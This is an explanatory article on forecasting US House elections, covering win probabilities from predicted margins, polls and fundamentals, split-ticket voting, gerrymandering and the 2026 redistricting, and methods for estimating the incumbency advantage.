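# Predicting election outcomes from incumbency and polling, and why competitive races with few polls matter most

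## What an election forecast predicts, and from what

An election forecast estimates an election's result before the vote, usually with a statement of how far off the estimate could be. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* (Mongrain and Stegmaier, 2024) dates the first models based on political and economic indicators to between the mid-1970s and the 1980s. News outlets and small specialist firms now publish forecasts too, and those for Congress cover hundreds of contests at once.

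The US House of Representatives has 435 voting members. Each serves a two-year term for one congressional district, and a state's share of the seats depends on its population, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The House Explained*. Some states once used a "general ticket", in which the whole state elected all its representatives and one party could win every seat. Congress ended this in 1967 with a law requiring single-member districts, which elect one representative each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Policy Fundamentals* (2024). A House election is therefore 435 separate elections on the same day. A party gains one seat for each district it wins, whatever the margin, and needs 218 seats for a majority.

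Every second House election is a midterm, held near the middle of a president's four-year term. The president's party tends to do worse in midterms than in presidential years. The most recent midterms were held on 3 November 2026 under Donald Trump, a Republican. Democrats won at least 259 seats, and three races were still undecided a month later, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026).

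### Vote shares, winners and majorities

A forecaster of House elections can try to predict a district's vote share, its winner, or the party that will control the chamber. A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Most models start with vote share, usually the two-party vote share, which is one party's votes divided by the two major parties' combined votes. The margin is the difference between the two parties' shares, so 54% to 46% is a margin of 8 points.

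Getting from a predicted margin to a chance of winning takes one more ingredient, the typical size of the model's past errors. The Decision Desk HQ's *2026 Forecast Methodology*, from a company that reports and forecasts election results, uses a standard formula for this. In simplified form it is

P(win) = Φ(m / σ)

where m is the predicted margin, σ is the standard deviation of past errors, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose σ is 8 points. A candidate with a predicted lead of 2 points then has about a 60% chance. A lead of 10 points gives 89%, and a lead of 24 points gives 99.9%. The model is equally unsure of the vote share in all three districts, but only in the first is there much doubt about the winner. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*,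 make the same point about presidential elections: a given uncertainty in vote share matters far more at 50/50 than at 55/45.

Gelman and colleagues think that predicting only the winner, rather than the vote share, discards too much information. Their example is the "13 keys to the presidency", a checklist with a reputation for picking every presidential winner over several decades. Landslides like 1972 and 1984 were easy to call, so their winners provide almost no information for training a model. The 1960 and 2000 elections were so close that picking the winner deserves no more credit than correctly guessing a coin flip. The vote shares from all of these elections provide useful information for training a model.

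Probabilities need their own tests, because a candidate with a 70% chance should sometimes lose. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The other common test is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0, but this is a mistake, because a score of 0 also requires certainty. A forecaster who always says 70%, for events that happen 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.21.

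Control of the chamber is hard to forecast because the seats do not move independently. FiftyPlusOne, the polling and forecasting site where Morris works, estimates it by running 40,000 simulations. Each one adds random errors, of the size that past forecasts had, to the predicted vote share in every seat and then counts the winners. A party's chance of a majority is the fraction of simulations in which it wins at least 218 seats. Part of the error in each simulation, called shared error, is the same in every seat. Including it is justified because polls understated Republicans nearly everywhere in 2016 and 2020, and understated Democrats in 2012 and 2022.

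If the two parties have even chances in each of 40 seats, and the results are independent, the Democrats would win 30 or more seats about once in 900 elections. But such a sweep would not be unusual if the polls were off by a few points in the same direction in all 40.

Morris lists the final probabilities that six forecasters and two betting exchanges gave for a Democratic House in 2026, which ranged from 84% to 98%. All favored the right party, but none of these probabilities shows who would win a particular district. Some House forecasts don't model districts at all. Mongrain and Stegmaier collected three House forecasts for 2024, which gave the Democrats 222, 215 and 211 seats. The forecast of 222 used national data on presidential approval and party popularity. The Democrats won 215. A model that does forecast each district can also look more accurate than it is when judged by its seat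 total, since ten wrong calls in each direction leave the total exactly right.

### Fundamentals, polls, ratings and prices

Forecasters work from four kinds of evidence.

Fundamentals are the predictors a forecaster can know without polls. For a House seat, the most important is partisan lean, or how much more the district votes for one party than the country does. FiftyPlusOne computes it from the last two presidential elections, with 80% of the weight on the more recent. If the Democratic candidate ran 6 points ahead of the national result in a district last time and 4 points ahead the time before, the lean is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 points, and a Democrat there should get about 55.6% of the two-party vote in a tied national election. The next most important predictor is incumbency, or whether the sitting member is running again. The incumbency advantage is the extra vote share a candidate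 gets from holding the seat, beyond what is expected from partisan lean. FiftyPlusOne also counts experience in elected office, money from individual donors, and the incumbent's results in earlier races.

A district poll measures how people plan to vote in one race. The generic ballot is a national poll question about which party's House candidate people will vote for. Forecasters use it to estimate the national swing, which is the shift in the vote from one election to the next that all districts share. According to FiftyPlusOne, nothing predicts a race better than recent, competent polls of that race. But pollsters publish no polls for the great majority of the 435 House districts. A race is under-polled if it has no public polls, or too few to establish who leads.

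Expert race ratings come from handicappers, mainly the Cook Political Report, Sabato's Crystal Ball and Inside Elections, who place each race on a scale from Safe Democratic through Toss-Up to Safe Republican. A safe seat is one that forecasters are almost certain one party will win. Handicappers use much of the same public data as other forecasters, but they also talk to campaigns and see private polls, and a statistical model can include that information only by using their ratings. However, handicappers are slow to update their ratings. In the five midterms before 2026, seats rated Toss-Up 180 days before the vote ended up favoring the party out of power by about 5 points on average, according to FiftyPlusOne.

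Market prices come from exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given candidate or party wins. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 60 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 60%. The idea is that people with money at stake will try hard to be right.

Forecasters disagree about whether to use these prices. Decision Desk HQ treats them as an independent signal and blends them in, with more weight where trading is heavier. FiftyPlusOne leaves them out because traders read the forecasts, which would make using the prices circular. The prices do not seem fully independent, since forecasters and markets were both drawing on opinion polls, directly or indirectly, as Fisher (2026) pointed out in *US midterms 2026* on the day of the vote. In Gelman's *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien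 cites his research with Robert Erikson, which found that prices add nothing to prediction when polls are also available. That research covered much bigger elections than House races, so it does not settle how much prices help in a district without polls. It is hard to see what public evidence traders would have there that a model lacks.

The forecaster then has to combine all this. Decision Desk HQ gives the polls in a race a weight that rises with their number n, up to a ceiling of n₀ polls:

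w = w_max × min(1, n / n₀)

The prediction is w times the polling average plus (1 − w) times the margin that the fundamentals imply, where w is the weight on the polls. The company does not publish its settings, but if the maximum weight were 0.8, reached at 10 polls, a race with 5 polls would get a weight of 0.4. If the fundamentals implied a Democratic lead of 2 points and the polls showed a lead of 6, the prediction would be a lead of 3.6. With no polls, the weight is zero, so the prediction depends only on the fundamentals and, if enough people are trading, a market price, however competitive the race is.

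FiftyPlusOne fills the same gap with a now-cast, an estimate of what polls of a race would show today. The estimate starts from the generic ballot and the district's past presidential vote, then adjusts for incumbents using a regression on the districts that have polls. By Election Day in a typical year, FiftyPlusOne's House forecast is about half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% ratings. Four months earlier, fundamentals have the largest weight. Ebanks, Katz and King's *ElectIt* instead publishes three versions of its forecast: one without any campaign polls, one that adds the generic ballot, and one that also adds all the district and state polls. Comparing the versions shows what the polls contribute.

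### Competitive races and close races

A race is competitive if, before the vote, both parties have a real chance of winning. It is close if the final margin is 10 points or less. Many races are both, but a Toss-Up can end in a 12-point win, and a seat that every handicapper rated safe can end within 3 points.

In Minnesota's 1st district in 2026, the Republican incumbent went into a recount 324 votes behind. The result was close, but whether the race was competitive depends on what people could have known in October.

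The difference matters for two reasons. Pollsters and modelers have to choose which races to work on before the votes come in, when they can't yet know which ones will be close. And grading forecasts only on races that turned out close selects the ones where forecasters were bound to look bad. But calling a race "competitive" takes judgment, and a handicapper and a model may well produce different lists.

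### The case for modeling under-polled races

FiftyPlusOne tested its model on past elections, using only the data available at the time. The favorite won in 96.2% of 1,959 House forecasts from 2016 to 2024. All but eight of the about 75 misses were in toss-ups, races where the leading candidate had less than a 65% chance of winning. Many of those misses are to be expected, since a candidate with a 60% chance should lose four times in ten. Better evidence could still move some of those 60% forecasts toward 90% or 10%.

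This suggests an argument that forecasters, especially those who use machine learning, should put their effort into modeling public opinion in competitive races with few or no polls. The argument rests on five premises, each of which is open to doubt.

1. **Structure settles most races in advance.** Anyone can look up how a district has voted and who holds it, and the reform group FairVote has projected most House winners from little more than that, long before the campaign. But a large enough national swing can carry off seats that looked settled.

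2. **A correct call in a settled race carries little information.** If everyone already knew who would win, a model earns nothing by agreeing. Against this, the margin in a safe seat can still be a fair test of a model even when the winner is not.

3. **In competitive races with many polls, a model adds little to the polls.** A plain average of a dozen good polls already shows roughly where the race stands. The worry here is shared error, because a dozen polls can all be wrong in the same direction, and a model that allows for this may be worth having.

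4. **In competitive races with few polls, the result is open and the evidence thin, so a good model of opinion adds most.** There may not be many such races, since pollsters go where the contest is: *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) reports that swing states get far more polls than other states, though its data are presidential and Senate polls, not House ones.

5. **It is possible to build such a model.** One candidate is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which estimates opinion in each district from one large national survey and census data, and the now-cast is another. The difficulty is that a race with few polls also gives a modeler little to check the estimate against, and FiftyPlusOne puts the uncertainty of its own now-cast in House seats without polls at about 9 points of margin, which is more than the lead in many competitive races.

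## Polarization and gerrymandering: why past votes predict most seats

Past votes predict the outcome of most House races because most voters back the same party for every office and most districts contain a comfortable majority for one party. Both patterns are stronger now than they were in 2000.

### The decline of split-ticket voting

When many voters split their tickets, choosing one party's candidate for president and the other's for the House, a district's presidential vote is a weak guide to its House result. The Downballot's *It's here*, a count of the 2024 presidential vote in all 435 districts, cites a Brookings Institution finding that 100 or more districts chose one party for president and the other for the House during most of the postwar era. In 2024 only 16 did. Thirteen voted for Trump and elected a Democrat to the House, and three voted for Harris and elected a Republican.

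The table gives figures for presidential years from Jacobson (2025), *The 2024 Presidential and Congressional Elections*, which tracks the change from one election to the next. The correlation is between a party's presidential vote and its House vote across districts, and a value of 1 would mean that the districts lie exactly on a straight line. For the last column, Jacobson used a logit regression to estimate each party's chance of winning a seat from the district's presidential vote, then counted how often the likelier party won.

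| Year | Correlation of House and presidential vote | Split districts | Winners predicted from the presidential vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.803 | 87 | 80.4% |
| 2004 | 0.839 | 60 | 86.4% |
| 2008 | 0.851 | 83 | 80.7% |
| 2012 | 0.952 | 26 | 94.0% |
| 2016 | 0.950 | 35 | 94.7% |
| 2020 | 0.987 | 16 | 95.9% |
| 2024 | 0.987 | 16 | 96.1% |

The biggest change came between 2008 and 2012. States had just redrawn their districts after the 2010 census, so voters' habits may not explain all of the change. The number of split districts has not risen above three dozen since then, according to Rasmussen Reports.

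The 96% probably overstates how well the presidential vote forecasts results. Jacobson appears to fit the model to the same election whose winners it then predicts, so the model already includes that year's national swing, which a forecaster would have to guess. Still, the figure was 96.1% in 2018 and 94.7% in 2022, both midterms, when the presidential vote was two years old.

Past votes predict most seats mainly because voters are loyal to their parties. In the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that Jacobson uses, 96.7% of Democrats and Republicans said they had voted for their own party's presidential candidate in 2024. About 95% of voters chose the same party for president and for the House.

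Suppose that 5% of a district's voters split their tickets. If half of them go each way, the House margin is the same as the presidential one. If they all go the same way, the House margin moves by 10 points, because each of them takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. So a popular candidate can win a district that the other party carried by a few points for president, but will struggle where the gap is over 10. Rasmussen Reports found that the presidential margin was under 10 points in all 16 districts that chose different parties for president and the House in 2024. The largest margin was in Maine's 2nd district, which Trump carried by nearly 10 points and the Democrat Jared Golden won.

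Some candidates attract far more split tickets than that. Ed Case, a Democrat in Honolulu, beat Harris's margin by 19 points, more than any other Democrat. But Harris had won the district by 25 points, so his extra support didn't change who won the seat.

FiftyPlusOne says partisan lean maps "nearly one-to-one" onto House margins, meaning a district one point more Democratic for president tends to be about one point more Democratic for the House. Individual districts deviate from this average. Split Ticket's *What Was the 2024 Congressional Popular Vote?* (2025) reports that the mean difference between presidential and House margins in seats both parties contested was 8.7 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 4.2 in 2024.

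A correlation of 0.987 is compatible with a typical miss of 4 points because districts vote so differently from one another. Harris lost Alabama's 4th district by 83% to 16% and won Pennsylvania's 3rd by 88% to 11%. A few points would not change the winner in either district, but they could easily do so in Arizona's 1st, which Trump carried by 51% to 48%.

### From a presidential vote to a House baseline

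Few states publish the presidential vote by congressional district. The Downballot's staff collect results precinct by precinct from hundreds of counties and add them up for each district. This is slow work, but when a state redraws its map, they can add up the same precincts for the new districts, which gives forecasters a past presidential vote for a district that has never held an election.

Suppose that the Democrat won 46% of the two-party vote in a district in 2024, when Harris won 49.25% nationally, and 48% in 2020, when Joe Biden won 52.3%. With FiftyPlusOne's 80/20 weights, the district's partisan lean is

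0.8 × (46 − 49.25) + 0.2 × (48 − 52.3) = −2.60 − 0.86 = −3.46

That gives the Democrat a baseline of about 46.5% in a tied year. Suppose Democrats win 54% of the national vote, as Fisher reported the ElectIt team expected on the day of the 2026 midterms. That is 4 points better than a tie, so the Democrat's share in the district rises to about 50.5%.

If the typical error is 8 points of margin, the Democrat's chance of winning rises from about 19% in the tied year to about 55%. Past votes show that either side could win the seat, but they aren't enough to predict which one will. In a district with a baseline of 70%, the same 4 points would hardly change the chance of winning.

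Adding the same national swing to every district is a simplification, but it is much more accurate than it used to be. By Jacobson's figures, the standard deviation of the swing across districts fell from 6.4 points of vote share in 2000 to 2.3 in 2024, the smallest ever observed.

Forecasters also have to decide how much weight to give each past election, which matters most where voters have recently shifted between parties. New Jersey's 9th district went from 59–40 for Biden in 2020 to 49–48 for Trump in 2024, though the Democratic House candidate, Nellie Pou, won it 51% to 46% that year. The 80/20 weights give the district a Democratic baseline of about 51.6%, while equal weights would give 53.8%. The right weights depend on whether the shift was a lasting move toward Republicans or only support for Trump himself.

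Some evidence supports the second reading. The Downballot found the sharpest shifts to Trump in heavily Latino districts, but Jacobson found that Trump's gains among Black and Hispanic voters had not so far extended to other Republican candidates. Split Ticket names urban districts in New York, Illinois and California that swung toward Trump while their House Democrats beat Harris's margin by double digits. A lean based mostly on 2024 could make districts like these look more Republican than they are in a House race.

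The handicapper Inside Elections uses a broader measure called Baseline. It combines all federal and state results from the past four election cycles to estimate what a typical Democrat or Republican would get in a district, according to Roll Call (2025). This makes it less dependent on how voters feel about one presidential candidate, but it must also be slower to reflect a permanent change in how a district votes.

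### FairVote's early projections

The simplest demonstration of how far past votes can go comes from FairVote, which has published House projections since the late 1990s. It campaigns for ranked choice voting and proportional representation. FairVote's *Monopoly Politics 2026* (2025) gives the whole method in one line:

projected share = district partisanship + incumbent modifier + national swing

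A district's partisanship is 50% plus half the difference between its presidential margin and the national margin. FairVote uses only the latest presidential election. Harris won Alabama's 2nd district by 8.32 points and lost nationally by 1.67, so the district's partisanship is 50 + (8.32 + 1.67) / 2, or about 55% Democratic.

FairVote's incumbent modifier gives every incumbent 1.1 points, then adds or subtracts the amount by which that member has beaten or missed expectations in up to three past races, with the most weight on the latest. Shomari Figures, the Democrat who won the Alabama seat in 2024, should have received 56.1% as an incumbent but got 54.6%, 1.5 points less. His projection for 2026 is therefore 55 + 1.1 − 1.5 = 54.6%, the same as his 2024 result. For a member with only one past race, the projection always equals the last result because the other terms cancel out.

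FairVote doesn't try to predict the last term, national swing, and sets it at zero. A seat with a projected margin of 12 points or more counts as safe, one between 6 and 12 points leans to a party, and anything closer is a toss-up. Figures's projected margin is 9.2 points, so the seat leans Democratic.

According to FairVote's *U.S. House results can be predicted with 98% accuracy*, this method correctly predicted 425 of 435 seats two years before the 2024 election, including all 360 high-confidence picks. It used no polls, and most of the challengers were not yet known. The method assumes a tied country, which made 2024 an easy year to predict. Trump won by only 1.5 points, and the average House district moved by just 0.4 points, by Jacobson's count.

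FairVote's report of 27 April 2025 rated 81% of House seats as safe for 2026, 11% as leaning and 8% as toss-ups. Its press release the next day, *18 Months from Election Day 2026, 81% of House seats are already decided* (2025), also rated 81% as safe (352 seats) but put toss-ups at 9% (38 seats).

FairVote wants Congress to replace single-member districts with larger ones that elect several members in proportion to the vote, and describing elections as "already decided" helps that campaign. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the group's motives are little reason to doubt the figures. But "decided" is too strong, because a projected margin of 12 points means 56% to 44%, and a 6-point swing in vote share would erase it. FairVote says its safe calls hold up even in wave years, when one party takes nearly all the toss-ups and perhaps a few leaning seats.

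FairVote's 2026 projection also used the districts that existed in April 2025, but nine states then held the election on new maps. No formula based on past votes could have avoided this problem.

### Packing and cracking

Gerrymandering means drawing district lines to favor a party or group. It works by wasting the other side's votes. A party that controls the map can pack opposing voters into a few districts, which they win by far more than they need, and crack the rest, spreading them across many districts so that they lose in each one.

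If parties A and B each have half the voters in a state with five districts of equal size, A can still win four seats by drawing one district where B gets 80% of the vote and four where B gets 42.5%.

The four seats have margins of 15 points, so FairVote's rule would call them all safe. But if 8 points of the vote swing to B across the state, B has 50.5% in each of them and wins all five seats. A more cautious mapmaker could have settled for three seats:

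| Map | B's share in each district | A's seats in a tied year | A's seats after an 8-point swing to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 80%, then 42.5% in four | 4 | 0 |
| Cautious | 72.5% in two, then 35% in three | 3 | 3 |

A party has to trade winning more seats against making its seats safer. The aggressive map is also harder to forecast, because the four seats are almost identical and a shared error is likely to flip all of them together.

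A gerrymander that loses seats for the party it was meant to help is sometimes called a "dummymander". Identifying one requires estimating how many seats the party would have won without the new map, because it might have lost the same seats on the old one. In the example, B has 58% of the vote after the swing and would also have won every seat if all five districts had been evenly balanced.

### Geography and deliberate line-drawing

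Even a mapmaker who didn't care who won would draw many lopsided districts. Democrats tend to live close together in cities, so compact districts pack them together, and rural areas lean heavily Republican. To measure the effect of gerrymandering, researchers need to know what a state's districts would look like if nobody had tried to help a party.

Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, made that comparison with simulated maps. For each state, and for the redistricting after the 2010 and 2020 censuses, they had an algorithm draw 5,000 maps under the legal rules that applied there, including equal populations, compact districts, few divided counties and the Voting Rights Act's protections for racial minorities. They then estimated the vote in every real and simulated district from precinct-level presidential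 results, adjusted to a tied national election.

The difference between the real maps and the simulated ones shows the effect of partisan line-drawing. The change in the simulated maps between the two rounds shows the effect of geography, since the method of drawing stayed the same while the voters moved or changed sides. The researchers counted the seats with an expected margin of under 5 points:

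| | 2010 round | 2020 round |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated neutral maps | 67 | 50 |
| Maps the states enacted | 47 | 34 |

Changes in geography removed about 17 competitive seats in a decade. Gerrymandering removed another 20 in the first round of redistricting and 16 in the second, or about 30% of the number under neutral maps each time. Gerrymandering therefore greatly reduces the number of competitive seats, but it doesn't explain why they became rarer, because its effect shrank slightly over the period. The decline came from geography, as the average Democratic chance of winning rose from 80% to 88% in the most urban quarter of districts and fell from 20% to 12% in the most rural quarter.

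Line-drawing also increased the number of very safe seats. The maps enacted in the 2020 redistricting round had 42 more seats with an expected margin of at least 20 points than the neutral maps did.

The effect these results attribute to geography partly reflects state law, because the simulated maps follow each state's redistricting rules and different rules would give different neutral maps. The 5-point cut-off is also narrow, since a district with an expected margin of 7 or 8 points can be competitive. But neutral maps everywhere would have left only about 50 of the 435 House seats within 5 points, so ending gerrymandering would not make most House races hard to predict.

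Gerrymandering affects the balance between the parties much less than it affects competition. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (*Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, 2022) applied the same approach to the 2020 redistricting round and found that Republican and Democratic gerrymanders mostly offset each other, with Republicans gaining about two seats on average. Jasny and colleagues estimated that the advantage was close to zero in a tied national election. They found that geography gave Republicans a much larger advantage of about 10 seats, down from 14 a decade earlier.

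Even when the gerrymanders cancel out, they make the House less responsive to voters. Kenny and colleagues found that a given shift in the national vote flips fewer seats than it would on neutral maps. This makes the House easier to forecast in an ordinary year. But a very large swing can flip the cracked seats, as the five-district example shows.

Small differences in the maps can still decide who controls the House when the national result is close. Republicans won 220 seats in 2024, including three they gained because North Carolina's Republican legislature redrew the state's map in 2023. Jacobson calculates that Democrats would have had a majority of 218 to 217 under the old map.

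### The maps of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. In summer 2025 Trump urged Republican states to do it early, starting with Texas, to protect the party's House majority in the midterms. By June 2026 Republicans thought they could gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats thought they could gain up to six from California and Utah, according to PBS. About two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

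Some of these maps did not begin as partisan projects. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, notes that Ohio's constitution required a new map and that Utah's new map followed a court ruling against its old one. California's voters approved theirs in direct response to Texas.

Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) describes how courts repeatedly changed the course of redistricting. Virginia's voters approved a map that favored Democrats, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the result. In April 2026, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* made it easier for a state accused of weakening Black voters' power to defend its map by saying that its aim was partisan. Louisiana, Alabama and Tennessee then targeted districts where Black voters had been electing their preferred candidates. In a clear example of cracking,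 Tennessee's legislators cut the Black share of voting-age residents in a Memphis district from 60.3% to 31.7%. Missouri's new map was not used in 2026 because opponents blocked it with an appeal to the US Supreme Court.

Analysts used two measures of how much the new maps hurt Democrats. The first is the national lead the party needed to win a House majority. If every district swings by the same amount, a party wins the House when it wins the median district, where half of the other districts are more Democratic and half are more Republican. After the 2024 election, that was Arizona's 1st, which Trump carried by about 3 points. Axios calculated that Democrats had to beat Harris's margins by 3.1 points to win a majority on the old maps and by 4.9 points on the new ones. Harris lost the national vote by 1.5 points, so the lead they needed rose from about 1.6 points to 3.4. Fisher reports that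 FiftyPlusOne and ElectIt, whose models also account for candidates, both put the required lead at about 4 points.

This is a real handicap, but it is smaller than in 2012, when Democrats needed to win by about 5.6 points by the same method. ElectIt's forecast of 54% of the two-party vote implied a Democratic lead of 8 points, about twice what they needed this time.

The other measure is seats, and the number the Democrats lose under the new map depends on how well they do. Harris won 205 districts on the 2024 map and would have won 200 on the new one, a loss of five. Fisher cites a *Washington Post* estimate from August 2026 that if Democrats won all of the districts that Cook rated most competitive, they would have 235 seats on the 2024 map and 223 on the new one, a loss of 12. Both figures can be right, because a map that adds slightly Republican seats hurts the Democrats most when they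 do well enough to have won the old versions of those seats but not quite well enough to win the new ones.

Forecasters could recalculate partisan lean for all the new districts from the precinct results, but an incumbent's own record was harder to carry over. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, ran in a district containing just 2.1% of the people in her old one, so her past results were almost no help in judging how the new district's voters felt about her.

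### Whether the new maps backfired

The day after the election, the National Democratic Redistricting Committee (NDRC) declared the Republican redistricting effort a complete failure. In the memo *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme*, NDRC president Bisognano (2026) compares the number of seats Republicans were aiming for with the net change in each state. Some of the results were still provisional.

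| State | Seats Republicans aimed to gain | Net change in Republican seats |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | −1 |
| Florida | 4 | 0 |
| Ohio | 2 | −3 |
| North Carolina | 1 | −6 |
| Missouri (new map blocked) | 1 | −1 |
| Alabama | 1 | 0 |
| Louisiana | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | 1 | 0 |

Republicans hoped to gain 16 seats in these states but had a net loss of 11. In Texas, for example, the party flipped one of its five targets but lost two seats it already held (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026, *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House*).

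Cameron also reports that on the morning of the election, Cook rated nine of the seats that Republicans had redrawn in their own favor as toss-ups or as leaning or likely Democratic, and Republicans lost all nine. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the nine were already expected to go Democratic and the count leaves out the redrawn seats that Cook thought Republicans would win.

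The bigger problem with these tallies is that they compare 2026 with 2024. Democrats did far better nationally in 2026, so Republicans would have lost seats on any map. Isolating the effect of redistricting means comparing the new maps with the old ones using the same voters. *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026), an analysis for the news site Votebeat, did this and found that Republicans won several more House seats than they would have on the 2024 maps. The new maps helped them in Texas and Florida, but North Carolina's was "maybe a dummymander", a gerrymander that backfires on the party that drew it.

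Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) quotes a similar analysis by the *New York Times*, which found that North Carolina was the only state where the Republican effort seemed to have backfired, "if only barely". Elsewhere the new maps either helped the party or made no difference. The newspaper also estimated that nonpartisan maps in every state might have brought Democrats close to a two-thirds majority, with nearly 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. Because this estimate uses neutral maps as the baseline, it includes the effect of older gerrymanders as well as the new ones.

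These analyses are more convincing than the NDRC's tally because they estimate what the maps changed. However, they assume that people would have voted the same way in the old districts, even with different candidates and perhaps different campaigns. Where the estimated effect is a single seat, as it may be in North Carolina, the result could depend on that assumption.

An aggressive gerrymander can leave the party that drew it with thin margins, as in North Carolina. The legislature redrew the districts in 2025 to gain one more Republican seat. Democrats then won 58% of the statewide vote and took the 3rd district by 258 votes, according to Sawyer (2026) in *Gerrymandering is Dumb. Just Look at North Carolina*. To make one district more Republican, a mapmaker has to take Republican voters from its neighbors, and with a margin that narrow, even a small transfer out of the 3rd could have been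 enough to lose the seat.

Birenbaum (2026), in *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short*, reports that the man who drew the Texas map said the aim was to make the targeted seats "winnable under the right circumstances", which is much more modest than promising five extra seats. The plan was partly a bet on Latino voters, the group that had moved most sharply toward Trump in 2024. If the mapmakers judged these districts by Trump's vote, they risked treating votes for Trump as votes for any Republican. A forecaster who puts 80% of the weight on the latest presidential election takes the same risk.

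## Incumbency and campaign money: what candidates add to the prediction

A district's past votes give forecasters a baseline for how a generic Democrat would do against a generic Republican. Real candidates do better or worse than that, and forecasters mostly look at whether one of them already holds the seat and how much money each has. Incumbents and big spenders both win most of the time. But they also tend to run in districts that favor their party, so forecasters have to work out how much incumbency and money add to the prediction once they know the district's partisan lean.

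### Re-election rates and the value of holding office

In 2024, 372 of the 383 House incumbents on the general-election ballot won, or 97%, according to FairVote. Another four had already lost their primaries. Incumbents would do nearly as well even if holding office gave them no advantage. In all but 16 districts, the House winner came from the party that carried the district for president, so a newcomer from the same party would probably have won most of the incumbents' seats too.

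The average winning margin in 2024 was 27 points. If 2 of those points came from being the incumbent, a candidate without them would still lead by 25 and be almost certain to win. In an evenly divided district, with a typical forecasting error of 8 points, the same 2 points would raise the incumbent's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The re-election rate is based mostly on lopsided districts, where the result doesn't show whether incumbency helped.

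Incumbents can win re-election at high rates even when voters are unhappy with Congress. *Record Lows Say Congressional Incumbents Deserve Reelection* (Brenan, 2026) reports that only 15% of Americans backed re-electing congressional incumbents shortly before the 2026 midterms, Gallup's lowest figure before any midterm. Roughly nine in ten of the incumbents on the November ballot still won.

An incumbent can have a large incumbency advantage, measured in vote share, and still have a high probability of defeat. Minnesota's 7th district favored Trump by about 30 points in 2016 and 2020, yet the Democrat Collin Peterson held it from 1991 until he lost in 2020. He must have had a very large personal following, but he was still at risk. An incumbent with no personal following is at almost no risk in a district where their party gets 70% of the vote.

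### Two ways to estimate the advantage

Comparing incumbents with other candidates doesn't show how much holding office helps, because incumbents have already won once. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) quotes the economist David Lee, who explains that if whatever made them successful lasts, they should do better than average in the next election even if holding office gives them no advantage.

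The political scientists Andrew Gelman and Gary King proposed a definition in 1990 that avoids part of this problem. They compared the vote a party would expect if it nominated the incumbent with the vote it would expect from the best other candidate willing to run. Ebanks, Katz and King use the same definition in *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024). In simplified form, the regression is

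v = β₀ + β₁ v′ + β₂ P + ψ I + error

where v is the Democratic share of the two-party vote, v′ is the Democratic share at the last election, and P records which party won last time. I is 1 if a Democratic incumbent is running, −1 if a Republican incumbent is running, and 0 if the seat is open. The incumbency advantage is ψ.

Suppose Democrats won 58% of the vote in two districts last time, and the member runs again in one but retires in the other. The districts have the same v′ and P, so their predicted Democratic votes differ by ψ. The regression includes P so that ψ excludes any benefit the party gets simply from having won the seat.

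The regression's weak point is that members choose when to retire. Ebanks and colleagues found that the members at most risk of defeat retire voluntarily more than three times as often as those at least risk. If members leave because of trouble that didn't show up in the last result, their party will do badly in the open seat mostly for reasons other than losing an incumbent, and the regression will overestimate ψ. In 2026 the Texas Republican Tony Gonzales gave up his seat after admitting to an affair with a former staff member, and Democrats won it by 8 points, according to ABC News' *House seats that Democrats didn't expect to win this year* (2026). That result is a poor measure of how much an ordinary incumbent adds to a party's vote.

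In a 2008 paper, Lee compared districts where a party barely won with districts where it barely lost. When a few hundred votes decide an election, which side wins is close to random, so the two groups of districts should be alike in everything except who holds the seat. Any gap between them at the next election is then an effect of holding the seat. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping* (2014) describes Lee's data as 6,558 observations of House elections from 1946 to 1998, and gives the estimate as 7.7 points of vote share.

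Lee got this number by fitting a curve to all of the elections and measuring the jump at a margin of zero. That is a little worrying, since landslides far from zero can bend the curve. Later researchers have used Lee's data as a test case for other methods, and the result has held up fairly well:

- *Regression Discontinuity Design under Self-selection* (2019) reports estimates between 7.6 and 7.8 points, with or without controls for earlier votes and the candidates' experience. If narrow wins are close to random, controls should make little difference.
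- The 2014 paper tried many definitions of "barely", with a stricter standard of proof to allow for having tried so many. The advantage was positive and statistically significant in every case.
- *Isotonic Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) assumes only that a party with a bigger margin now won't, on average, get a smaller share next time. It also rules out an advantage of zero, but with a wider range of possible values.

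The 7.7 points can't be compared directly with ψ. When a Democrat barely wins instead of barely losing, the district has a Democratic incumbent instead of a Republican one, so I changes from −1 to 1 and the vote moves by twice ψ. If every narrow winner ran again and nothing else mattered, 7.7 points would mean a ψ of about 3.9. But some winners retire before the next election, and the party keeps whatever benefit remains, so Lee's figure measures the party's advantage, only part of which is personal to the incumbent.

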